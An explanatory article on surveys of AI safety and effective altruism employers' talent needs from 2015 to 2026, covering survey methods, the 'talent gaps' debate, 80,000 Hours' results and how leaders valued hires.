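# Surveys of what AI safety employers need: talent shortages reported by organisation leaders, 2015 to 2026

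## What a talent-needs survey asks, and what its answers can show

In a talent-needs survey, employers report which people they lack, by questionnaire or interview. Since 2016 several organisations have run such surveys among the leaders of groups that work on AI safety, meaning research, policy and supporting work intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The earliest surveys grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and their respondents worked at animal and global-health charities as well as at institutes concerned with AI. Surveys specific to AI safety followed from 2023. Career advisers have used the answers to decide which paths to recommend, and training programmes to decide whom to admit.

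The employers differ a great deal in size and legal form. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts those that work directly on AI safety research into four groups: safety teams inside companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; independent technical organisations, mostly nonprofits; academic labs; and governance organisations, such as think tanks. It divides the independent technical organisations into small ones, with fewer than ten full-time staff, and growing ones, with ten to thirty. Philanthropic funders also count as employers here, because they employ grantmakers and because their grants determine how many posts most of the nonprofits can offer. The largest philanthropic funder in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

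Most of these surveys were run by organisations that help people into AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ran the first three. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises conferences for the effective altruism (EA) movement, surveyed invitees to its Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting of EA leaders, and later invitees to the Meta Coordination Forum, a similar meeting. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers through a mentored fellowship, interviewed employers in 2024 and again in late 2025. Each organisation wanted the answers for its own work. MATS, for example, explained in its 2024 study that it follows the field so that its fellowship keeps meeting the needs of safety teams.

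### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to offer leaders a list of skills and let them pick. For 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), leaders could choose up to six entries from a list of 23 to show what their own organisation would need over the next five years, and then do the same for effective altruism as a whole. They had to limit their choices but not rank them, so a leader's most urgent need and sixth choice counted equally. The results also depend on which options the survey's writers include. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reported on an August 2016 questionnaire that offered six roles: generalist researchers, web developers, managers, operations staff, marketers and administrators. An employer looking for an AI researcher or a policy expert could mention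 this only in a comment.

A surveyor can also ask for a rating, for example "From 0 (not at all) to 4 (severely), how far does a lack of suitable people hold you back?" In 2016, 80,000 Hours used a single scale on which 1 meant mainly short of talent, 3 was neutral and 5 meant mainly short of money. A leader who lacked both and a leader who lacked neither would have had to give the same answer, 3. The following year's survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), used two separate scales from 0 to 4. Ratings can also measure something other than a shortage. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked leaders to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable each skill would be to recruit for across the EA movement, and a very valuable skill can still be easy to find.

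In trade-off questions, employers name the sum of money they would value as much as having a particular person on staff. For example, an employer might be asked, "How large a donation would make up for losing the programme manager you hired last spring?" Small changes in wording can change the answer a lot. 80,000 Hours later acknowledged that the 2016 version didn't specify whether the donation came once or every year; if a hire stays four years, the two readings differ by a factor of four. The 2017 question was about a typical recent hire who would have been unavailable, to that employer or anyone else, for a further three years. Rethink Priorities instead asked leaders to compare their preferred applicant with their second choice, and then with an empty post.

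A director's answer can vary widely depending on the period counted and whether the runner-up would fill the post, even if their view of the applicants stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical director thinks the best applicant would add $400,000 of value a year beyond salary, and the runner-up $350,000. Over one year, losing the best applicant costs $50,000 if the runner-up takes the post and $400,000 if it stays empty. Over three years, the costs are $150,000 and $1.2 million.

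The remaining method is the open interview, with prompts such as "Tell me about the last post you struggled to fill." For a 2024 study, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes, all on condition of anonymity. An interviewer can ask what a leader means by "strong researcher", which a tick-box question can't do. After its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours was disappointed with some of its own questions and considered interviewing fewer people at length the next time. However, the 2024 study gives a consensus without saying how many interviewees held each view, and MATS described its 23 interviews of late 2025 as a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

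### Why ticks are not vacancies

The number of leaders who report needing a skill doesn't show how many jobs are open. Suppose that 20 of 37 leaders tick "operations", the work of running an organisation's budgets, offices, events and hiring. If each of the 20 led a separate organisation with one funded operations post to fill, there would be 20 open jobs. But four of them might be colleagues at one foundation who admire its operations team and expect it to grow at some point. Another ten might want to hire somebody in year four if a grant comes through, and the other six might have filled the post last month and ticked the box because the work matters. In that case, no jobs would be open. There could also be well over 20 open jobs, if several of the leaders wanted five people each.

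The 2018 questionnaire went to individuals rather than organisations, so one organisation could supply several answers. Four respondents came from Open Philanthropy and three from 80,000 Hours itself. There were 37 respondents, but the average question drew 25 answers. Twenty ticks are 54% of 37 people but 80% of 25, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows who skipped the question. Respondents who ticked what "EA as a whole" needs were not describing any employer's hiring plans.

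Justen, Base and Li, three CEA staff members, reported on a 2023 questionnaire to AI safety experts. In the comments, a reader asked how many people the organisations planned to hire in each role, and whether respondents meant to employ such people themselves or only thought the work important and hoped somebody else would pay for it. The questionnaire had not asked for the number of planned hires, which is the number that matters to anyone weighing a risky career change.

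Stated demand is what employers say they need when asked, while observed demand is how they behave, including the posts they advertise, the people they hire, the pay they offer and the time they take to fill a post. In 2016, 80,000 Hours tried to measure behaviour with a questionnaire by asking leaders what share of management time went on hiring and on fundraising, but the answers were still the leaders' own estimates.

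Stated demand is likely to be too high, because leaders can say they need staff without committing to hire anyone. Observed demand can miss real needs. An employer that has given up on finding a suitable person may never advertise, one that hires through personal contacts doesn't post the job, and a group without money won't advertise however badly it needs staff. When the two measures differ, the difference needs explaining, and neither is automatically right.

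### What "we are short of people" can mean

Surveyors and respondents have used a few terms that sound more exact than they are. In this literature, a bottleneck is the input that would most expand what an organisation or a field can do if there were more of it. An organisation is talent constrained when its main limit is a lack of suitable people, and funding constrained when its main limit is a lack of money.

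80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* offered a narrower test. It counts an organisation as talent constrained when someone able to take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by "earning to give", which means working elsewhere for high pay and donating part of it. The article also describes a flaw in this test. If one group needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organiser, with equal value at stake, the second group counts as more talent constrained merely because an operating officer could earn much more in business, and so donate more, than an organiser could.

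80,000 Hours notes that an organisation can be short of both talent and money, for example if it has a simple plan that needs many expensive, hard-to-find specialists. An organisation can also be short of neither, and be held back by limited management capacity or by not knowing what to do next.

When a director says "we can't find engineers", the remark could describe at least four situations. Hardly anyone may apply, because few people know that the organisation exists. Hundreds may apply without any of them meeting the bar, which is common where the post calls for an unusual combination of skills. The director may have good applicants but nobody to supervise them. One employer who commented on the 80,000 Hours survey of 2017 thought the difficulty lay in "coming to trust and train people", not in a lack of people who could eventually do the work. Or the pay may be too low. Economists reasonably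 respond to any reported shortage by first asking why the employer does not offer more.

Employers that report a talent shortage may have good reasons not to raise pay. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that must offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, and must then raise everyone's pay to be fair. If the old salary was $100,000, the wage bill rises from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the eleventh person costs $210,000, more than twice what each colleague cost before. Some employers, including universities, also face institutional limits on pay, and candidates who care mainly about the mission may not respond much to money. These obstacles help explain why an employer might accept a shortage at the current salary, but they do not show that higher pay would fail to reduce it.

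Different kinds of shortage need different remedies. Advertising helps when few people apply, and training helps when applicants fall short of the bar. If the shortage is of supervisors, a larger supply of beginners does not relieve it and may only leave more people waiting for positions, whereas hiring one experienced manager could make room for several beginners. A career adviser who hears only "we need researchers" cannot tell which remedy to recommend.

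A shortage also doesn't make jobs easy to get. 80,000 Hours put the usual acceptance rate at between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer that accepted applicants at three times the usual rate would still reject between 70% and 97% of them. Shortages often exist because few people meet the requirements. Employers tend to describe what they lack over the next year or so, whereas a student choosing a degree is planning for the next five to twenty years.

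### Sources of error, and the main surveys

Three kinds of error can affect all of these surveys. The choice of respondents shapes the result, as in 2019, when the survey went to the 58 people CEA staff had picked to invite to the Leaders Forum. The way questions are asked also matters, because a leader with half an hour to spare may misread a hypothetical, give a gut reaction or repeat last year's published figure. Finally, incentives may bias the results, since an employer that reports a shortage may attract applicants and grants, and a surveyor that trains or advises candidates has an interest in hearing that employers need them.

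The table lists the main surveys and interview studies. The 2019 entry is Gertler's *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*. The interviewees in the last entry, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, were mostly experienced professionals trying to enter the field, with a smaller group of organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment and training.

| Date | Who ran it, or title | Respondents | Method |
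|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 80,000 Hours | 16 organisations | Questionnaire |
| August 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 38 people; 6 others did not reply | Questionnaire, mostly at the Leaders Forum |
| June 2018 | 80,000 Hours | 37 people; 18 others did not reply | Questionnaire, mostly at the Leaders Forum |
| 2019 | Gertler, for CEA | 58 people invited | Questionnaire, by email to Leaders Forum invitees |
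| 2023 | Justen and colleagues, for CEA | 19 of 54 AI safety experts | Questionnaire |
| Winter and spring 2024 | yams and colleagues, for MATS | 31 interviews | Anonymous interviews |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities, with CEA and 80,000 Hours | 25 forum attendees, plus 7 responses from other organisations | Questionnaire, with 30 minutes set aside at the forum |
| Late 2025 | MATS | 23 interviews | Interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders |
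| 2026 | *New talent is coming to AI safety* | 18 experienced newcomers, 7 leaders and talent practitioners | Interviews |

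## 2015 to 2017: the "talent gaps" argument and the first surveys

Effective altruism began with the question of how to spend money well. Its most successful organisation was GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and its most distinctive career path was earning to give. By August 2015, 80,000 Hours had asked its team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should earn to give in the long term, and the median answer was 15%. Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, thought this was much too low for the movement as a whole and suggested 50%, or even 80%.

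Wildeford started from how much money each charity worker can put to use. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per person. In one survey, people earning to give donated an average of $9,500 a year, so matching one such worker would take 263 donors. The same calculation for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, produced a much lower figure. On the assumptions least favourable to his case, Wildeford found that one donor was needed for every 1.4 workers. He reported this as 29% of people earning to give, although one donor in every 2.4 people is about 42%.

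80,000 Hours replied that the result was no surprise, because he had chosen two of the charities best able to absorb money. In research, policy or international relations, it said, a talented person might achieve a lot where a donor could achieve little. A recruiter at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical work on AI safety, disagreed with both sides. The recruiter asked whether MIRI would be short of talent or of money if it offered a world-class researcher $50,000 a year and found nobody. MIRI did have more trouble finding mathematicians than raising funds, but with reliable funding it could run seminars at Berkeley and Stanford and hire researchers to spend much of their time recruiting. According to *Talent vs funding constraints*, Vipul Naik had similarly suggested in March 2014 that these organisations might not be paying enough.

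### The argument of November 2015

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours expanded the reply to Wildeford into *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He called the focus on funding gaps one of the community's more serious mistakes. He said it led people to put too much weight on earning to give and too little on gaining expertise, and to overlook causes that money alone couldn't advance. By a "talent gap", he meant that a cause lacked a particular type of worker, so that adding one paid worker of that type would achieve much more than adding money equal to the worker's salary. 80,000 Hours later admitted that the phrase had caused confusion.

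This test leaves out what the worker could donate. Suppose a researcher costs an institute $60,000 a year and does work the institute values as highly as a $150,000 donation. The institute has a talent gap by Todd's definition, but if the same person could donate $200,000 a year from a job in finance, the institute should prefer the $200,000. A talent gap alone doesn't show that a given person should stop earning to give, and Todd still recommended that path to people with a really good fit for very high-earning work.

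Todd's evidence on AI safety came from conversations and recent grants. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had raised large academic grants for safety research, and he thought they might not be able to fill every post. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that ran a grants competition with part of the money. Todd also knew of funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but saw too few good ones. He didn't expect higher salaries to help much, because the skills take years to acquire and few people were interested. Other funders worried that the research might not be tractable at all.

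The grants competition only partly supports him. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes nearly 300 applicants competing for about $6 million, which was too little to fund all the promising proposals. Money was the limit until Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the competition could fund every proposal the review panel had judged strongest, and 37 projects received grants. But its staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had implied. Some good teams may also have left because the grants were small. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. In any case, people who apply for a research grant may not want a job at an AI safety institute.

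Todd also drew on evidence from biomedical research. 80,000 Hours had asked four biomedical professors how much money they would give up each year to gain an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd later linked such answers to laboratories often paying researchers the same even when one produces several times as many papers as another. An excellent extra researcher is then a bargain for the laboratory, but a typical graduate can infer very little from this about how much anyone needs them.

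Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had also asked 15 leaders of effective altruist organisations which people they most needed. Todd listed the themes that came up more than once, including AI safety researchers, people who knew the policy world, managers and operations staff. He didn't say how many leaders had mentioned each. The idea of a shortage was already spreading. *Working at EA organizations series* (2015) describes interviews with employers that began that October, partly because "we increasingly hear about the community being talent constrained".

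Todd also estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, and he expected Open Philanthropy to go from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of capable workers as quickly. The tenfold estimate looks too high compared with what donors themselves expected. In 2016, 80,000 Hours polled 22 donors to the movement's own organisations. According to its updated 2017 total, they were giving $11.1 million a year and expected to give $38.7 million five years later, about three and a half times as much, though the poll was too small to settle the matter. 80,000 Hours warned that these organisations, many of which had been growing by more than 50% a year, could run short of money unless they found new donors. Todd's broader forecast, that money would grow faster than the supply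 of workers, did better. *Is effective altruism growing?*, a follow-up from 2021, estimated that the surplus of money relative to people was larger than in 2015, although the gap had seemed to be closing for some years in between.

### August 2016: sixteen organisations

Sixteen organisations answered the first 80,000 Hours questionnaire. Ten (63%) were looking for generalist researchers, seven (44%) for web developers and seven for managers. Six wanted operations staff, and five each wanted marketers and administrators. At least five of the 16 were involved in work on risks from AI: MIRI, AI Impacts, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, and Open Philanthropy, which had made those risks a priority for its grants in 2015. The form did not list an AI role, but two respondents asked in the comments for mathematicians and AI researchers. Several respondents wrote that the community needed specialists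 more than generalists, so generalists ranked first partly because of the options on the form.

The demand for web developers conflicted with 80,000 Hours' earlier advice against software engineering, which it had given because the community already seemed to have so many engineers. In 2016, *Is the community short of software engineers after all?* named five employers, including 80,000 Hours itself, that had not found it easy to hire engineers committed to effective altruism. One suggested explanation was that many people had entered the field but few had become skilled enough for these posts. In the 2017 survey, eight respondents wanted web developers for their own organisation, but none thought the wider movement needed more of them. Some employers had filled their posts by then.

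Twelve organisations answered the trade-off question, which asked what donation would make them indifferent to having hired their most recent recruit. The mean was $505,000 and the median $307,000, because a few very high answers pulled up the mean. 80,000 Hours first concluded that someone who could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would otherwise spend in such a job should earn to give. The question had not specified whether the donation was made once or every year, so 80,000 Hours converted the mean to a yearly range of $126,000 to $505,000 and the median to one of $77,000 to $307,000 in March 2017. The lower ends assume a single payment spread over about four years in the job. Because $200,000 falls within both ranges, the survey no longer showed which career was better for an engineer who could donate that much a year.

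On the five-point scale, where low numbers meant a shortage of talent, the average was 2.1, or 1.6 when larger organisations were given more weight. Yet management teams spent an average of 9% of their time on hiring and 12% on fundraising. 80,000 Hours asked why leaders who lacked people would spend so much time on fundraising. It suggested that suitable candidates might not exist, that organisations might be putting too little effort into hiring, or that managers might be busy retaining staff, which the question probably didn't capture.

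The difference between 9% and 12% is too small to support a strong conclusion. The median was 10% for both activities, and the organisation that spent the most time on fundraising was a new one trying to expand. Fundraising may also explain why money was not the main problem, since a director who stopped writing to donors would soon report a shortage of funds.

### August 2017: who answered, and what they ticked

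For the second survey, 80,000 Hours tried to reach every organisation with full-time staff whose founders identified strongly with effective altruism. Most of the 38 respondents filled in the form at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, and 80,000 Hours emailed groups that hadn't attended. Eight respondents worked at organisations that built AI or studied its risks: three at the Future of Humanity Institute, two at MIRI, and one each at AI Impacts, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the AI company DeepMind. 80,000 Hours called DeepMind a "slightly odd inclusion" but kept the answer because the person had recently left another surveyed organisation. Another five respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded AI safety among other causes. The sample did not include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

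One respondent, commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the results, counted 14 other respondents working on building the movement or choosing between causes, 12.5 on the far future (which included the AI organisations), 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals. 80,000 Hours replied that the results were still informative about the groups that had taken part. The results are hard to apply to AI safety in particular, because people working at the AI organisations made up only about a fifth of the sample and 80,000 Hours published no separate results for them.

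Respondents said which skills their own organisation needed to attract and which they wanted to see more of in effective altruism as a whole. The table gives the number of votes for ten of the 19 skills.

| Skill | My organisation | EA as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what is important | 20 | 21 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 |
| Management | 15 | 18 |
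| Operations | 10 | 13 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 | 6 |
| Other maths, quantitative or statistics experts | 10 | 1 |
| Machine learning and AI technical expertise | 9 | 14 |
| Web development | 8 | 0 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 |
| Biology or life sciences experts | 2 | 9 |

Good calibration, the top-ranked skill, means being as confident as the evidence warrants. This is not much help to a career adviser, because no degree course teaches it directly. 80,000 Hours admitted that such descriptions were "frustratingly vague" and close to a statement that employers wanted really smart people.

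Government and policy experts received more votes than any other skill in the right-hand column, but came fourteenth of 19 for respondents' own organisations. 80,000 Hours explained that many people in the community thought subject specialists, including policy experts, were scarce and needed for the most pressing problems. The gap probably also arose because the surveyed organisations mostly did research, made grants or built the movement, and few had a post for a former civil servant. The policy careers that Todd had recommended in 2015 were in government, think tanks and lobbying groups, and hardly any employers of that kind took part. The 23 votes are therefore best read as advice about where more people should go, largely from leaders who would not be hiring them.

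80,000 Hours ranked the skills by adding the two columns, which put policy experts fourth. The sum combines employers' own needs with their opinions about everyone else's. It also makes it harder to see the opposite pattern for mathematicians and statisticians. Ten respondents wanted them for their own organisations, but only one thought the movement lacked them.

Machine learning and AI expertise received 9 votes as a need of respondents' own organisations and 14 as a need of the movement. Nine is close to the number of respondents at AI organisations, but 80,000 Hours kept individual answers private, so the votes may have come from elsewhere, such as a funder that needed someone to assess AI grants. The 9 may also be too low, because MIRI's recruiter had described a search for mathematicians and a MIRI respondent could have ticked "other maths" instead. The 2016 list had no AI option, so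 the two surveys can't show whether the need had grown.

### Doubling the money or doubling the applicants

On separate scales from 0 to 4, organisations rated themselves 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint. 80,000 Hours checked this by asking how much more good each organisation would do over the next three years if its funding doubled rather than staying constant, and how much more if its "quality-adjusted pool of applicants" doubled. Weighted towards larger organisations, the answers from 18 people averaged 28% more good from doubled funding and 49% more from the doubled pool. The simple averages were closer together, at 36% and 48%.

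Both versions favour applicants, but they don't show which shortage is cheaper to fix. Doubling the funding of an organisation with a $2 million budget costs donors another $2 million a year. Doubling its pool of good applicants might cost a few thousand dollars in advertising, or it might take ten years of training new researchers. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that respondents may have interpreted a doubled pool differently. One director might imagine twice as many applicants of the usual standard, and another twice as many people worth hiring.

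The size-weighted averages depend heavily on a few people. 80,000 Hours gave each organisation a weight equal to its share of the combined budgets and divided that weight among its respondents. GiveWell's share was about 20%, so a single GiveWell respondent would have had a weight of 20%, and two would have had 10% each. If the single respondent had changed an answer on the doubling question from 30% to 80%, the weighted average would have risen by 10 points, about half the gap between the two results. The same change would have raised a simple average of 18 answers by less than 3 points. Weighting by budget also gives a large evaluator of global health charities far more influence than a small AI institute. 80,000 Hours published both kinds of average for this reason, and said that in most cases they did not differ much.

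Some errors were unrelated to weighting. Many respondents answered one of the harder questions in reverse, so that someone who meant 10 would have written one tenth. 80,000 Hours took this as evidence that people had answered quickly and without serious analysis. Such mistakes matter most for questions about ratios and large sums, including the 2017 question on the value of new hires, where the median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The votes on skills are less prone to this error, because it's hard to reverse an answer by mistake when ticking an option such as "management".

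### Numbers, seniority and pay

At the same Leaders Forum, 80,000 Hours ran a second questionnaire on where the movement lost potential contributors. The 22 respondents saw little need to reach more newcomers. They thought it more important to move people already involved into the highest-impact work, and then to help them achieve more there. 80,000 Hours agreed, and had spent the previous year shifting its material in that direction.

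Joey (2017), in *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, made a similar point as an employer. He had founded Charity Science, a global poverty group whose health project took part in the 2017 survey. He needed a few excellent people, mostly for senior posts, whereas community-building groups tended to count event attendees and donation pledges. 80,000 Hours largely agreed and mentioned its job board and its plan to hire coaches who specialised in particular causes.

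The comments under his article soon turned to pay. Joey wrote that Charity Science had tried salaries between $10,000 and $50,000 without finding that higher pay brought better candidates. When asked for details, he explained that the job advertisements generally hadn't named a salary, and that the organisation had often asked strong candidates in late interviews what they wanted to earn. One commenter pointed out that people who needed $45,000 might never have applied to a charity known for low pay, so his experience could not show what a higher advertised salary would do.

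Respondents to the 2017 survey disagreed on the same question. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Another wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist". Joey considered advertising his next senior post at $50,000 to $100,000 to see what happened. He predicted more applications overall, but still between zero and two from people he would seriously consider.

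## 2018: the repeated survey and the money value put on a hire

80,000 Hours surveyed the Leaders Forum again in June 2018, when it was still unclear whether better pay would bring better applicants. It repeated most of the previous year's questions, added some new ones, and emailed earlier participants to fill gaps. Of the 55 people it approached, 37 (about two-thirds) answered, compared with 86% in 2017.

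Only five respondents worked at organisations concerned solely with AI, one each at AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI. Three more worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studied AI along with other dangers, bringing the total to eight, the same as in 2017. Another four came from Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours again published no separate results for the AI organisations. Because some organisations had more respondents than others, it also recounted the answers with one vote per organisation, and its conclusions held.

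### Operations moves to the top

80,000 Hours reported as its key finding that answers to the repeated questions had changed little in a year, which made it more confident in the 2017 results. The votes on skills only partly fit that finding. A dash in the table means the form did not list the option that year.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | EA as a whole, 2017 | EA as a whole, 2018 | Sum, 2017 | Sum, 2018 |
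|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 | 23 | 41 |
| Management | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 37 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 | 33 | 33 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 7 | 23 | 23 | 29 | 30 |
| Machine learning and AI technical expertise | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 23 | 30 |
| Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what is important | 20 | – | 21 | – | 41 | – |
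| Drive to work out what matters most and set priorities | – | 10 | – | 15 | – | 25 |
| Movement building and public speaking | 8 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 13 |

The votes for generalist researchers and policy experts barely changed. As before, policy experts led the list for the movement as a whole, but few leaders wanted them for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the 23 people who voted for them wanted policy experts to enter government, work on policy at outside organisations, or found new ones. AI expertise gained seven votes, five of them for the movement as a whole. The number of respondents at AI organisations hadn't changed, so the gain probably came from leaders elsewhere, or from AI employers who hadn't chosen it before.

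Operations rose from 23 votes in 2017 to 41 in 2018. Total votes also rose, from 312 to 361, but a proportional rise would have taken operations only to about 27. 80,000 Hours called this one of the most notable changes, but concluded that the results had stayed "fairly constant" and that the needs looked stable enough for people to build skills around them. Two surveys ten months apart are weak evidence for that advice. 80,000 Hours cited the demand for web developers in 2016 as an example of how quickly needs could change.

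The list of options had changed too. In 2017 the most popular answer was good calibration and wide knowledge, with 41 votes. The 2018 form dropped this option but had three similar new ones: the drive to work out what matters most (25 votes), forecasting ability (12) and broad general knowledge (9). Their combined 46 votes overstate the number of people, since a leader could tick more than one, but there is no sign that leaders had stopped wanting good judgement. If 80,000 Hours had kept the single option, it might have come close to operations or matched it.

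### The operations article

80,000 Hours also published an article by Todd and Roman Duda that called operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, dates it to March 2018. A later version, *Operations management*, draws largely on the 2017 survey and on 12 people who had worked in such roles. It ranks skills by what leaders wanted for their own organisations and leaves out answers that aren't job roles, such as good calibration. Operations came third, behind generalist research and management. In the full table, operations had tied with administrators and mathematicians on ten votes, but the article's ranking omits the mathematicians.

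The article may have influenced the answers in June, though nobody asked respondents whether they had read it. Its contributors included staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Open Philanthropy, all of which had people in the 2018 sample. 80,000 Hours also released a podcast episode on operations on 22 June, and a second on 11 July, after most leaders had responded.

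The need for operations staff may really have grown. 80,000 Hours argued that small teams get by with few systems, and that operations matter far more once a team grows from five people to thirty, as many of these organisations were beginning to do. The votes give this some support. An article should change directors' views of the whole movement more easily than their views of their own organisation, yet the votes for "my organisation" rose by ten and those for the movement by eight. But a director who has just read about the value of operations staff may start to blame late invoices and a badly run office on a missing hire. 80,000 Hours then described the 2018 demand as consistent with its article, which is weak confirmation if the article helped produce the demand.

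"Operations" was also a broad term. Colin Bested pointed out in the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), the forum post announcing the results, that it could mean building a financial system, managing projects, running an office, assisting an executive, organising events or hiring staff. One leader might have ticked the box with a chief operating officer in mind and another with an events assistant in mind. The form also listed administrators and managers separately. Another commenter thought the shortage was already "a lot better now", after 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism had steered people towards these jobs.

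### Three years without a colleague

The survey's most widely discussed figures came from the trade-off question. 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of "a typical recent Senior/Junior hire" and say how much money they would need to receive that day to be indifferent about that person having to stop working for them or anyone else for the next three years. Typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research and chief executive or founder. Typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer.

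| Hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $8,200,000 | $19,000,000 |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $7,400,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $3,210,000 |

In 2018 the 90th percentile of leaders' valuations was more than fifty times the 10th for both senior and junior hires. Nine of 27 leaders valued a senior hire at $10 million or more, and seven valued a junior hire at $1 million or more. The averages are a poor guide to a typical leader's answer. In its 2017 report, 80,000 Hours gave the senior average as $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier. If 24 people answered, the outlier must have been about $100 million.

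80,000 Hours described the answers as very similar to those of 2017. That is true of the senior averages and the 90th percentile, but the senior median tripled and the junior median rose by 80%. Part of the increase may come from a change in wording. In 2017 leaders imagined that a recruit had not been available to hire for another three years, while in 2018 they imagined losing someone already at work, with half-finished projects and colleagues who depended on them. Leaders could name a higher sum for that loss even if their opinion of their staff hadn't changed. The opening summary of the 2018 results still presented the figures as the value of having the right person available three years earlier, which is closer to the 2017 question.

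80,000 Hours also put the 2018 question to people who worked on animal welfare and global poverty. Six of them answered, with medians of $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, a little under a tenth of the medians in the main sample. Reported shortages don't easily explain the gap, because the two groups gave similar ratings. Nine people in the poverty and animal group rated their organisations 2.6 for funding constraint and 3.6 for talent constraint on a scale from 1 to 5. The main sample gave 1.5 and 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is 2.5 and 3.8 if the two scales line up point for point. Six answers are too few to show why the sums differ so much, but the sums evidently depend on something besides a shortage of staff, such as how much good an extra dollar would do at the respondent's organisation.

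### What a funder should pay for an AI safety researcher

80,000 Hours also wanted to put a money value on careers outside the surveyed organisations, so it asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add to the community someone who could get a particular kind of job. Eighteen people answered.

| Person added to the community | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
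|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,290,000 | $8,200,000 |
| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1,430,000 | $3,950,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Senior US government security staffer working on AI | $450,000 | $2,500,000 | $11,830,000 | $21,500,000 |
| Policy researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1,600,000 | $3,800,000 |
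| China specialist starting a master's in public policy | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,130,000 | $5,900,000 |

These values cover the whole contribution of a person who would otherwise never have joined, so 80,000 Hours expected them to exceed the value of three years' work, but they didn't always. The median for a technical AI safety researcher was $2.5 million, below the $3 million that leaders put on three years' work by a recent senior hire.

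One of the two questions was about donations to the respondent's own organisation. The other was about Open Philanthropy's funds, and respondents had to guess what those funds would otherwise buy. 80,000 Hours thought that some had pictured that year's grants to similar work, and others the last dollar the foundation would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. A leader who imagined less valuable grants would be willing to pay far more for the same researcher. The figures are also closer to opinions about careers than to offers, because most respondents were valuing somebody they would not employ themselves.

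### Two hires later for one hire now

Another new question was meant to show how urgently organisations needed people. Leaders thought of a good recent hire and said how many years of delay would make them indifferent between getting that person when they did and getting two equally able people later. 80,000 Hours converted each answer into a yearly discount rate, the share of a hire's value lost with each year of delay.

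If the rate is r, a hire who arrives after X years is worth 1/(1 + r)^X of a hire today. Two such hires are worth one today when 2/(1 + r)^X = 1. Therefore (1 + r)^X = 2, and

r = 2^(1/X) − 1.

The median answer was two years, which gives an annual rate of 2^(1/2) − 1, or 41%. An answer of six years gives 12%. Three of the 24 respondents answered six months, which gives 2^(1/0.5) − 1, or 300%. Taken literally, that rate makes one hire today worth four in a year's time, sixteen in two years and sixty-four in three.

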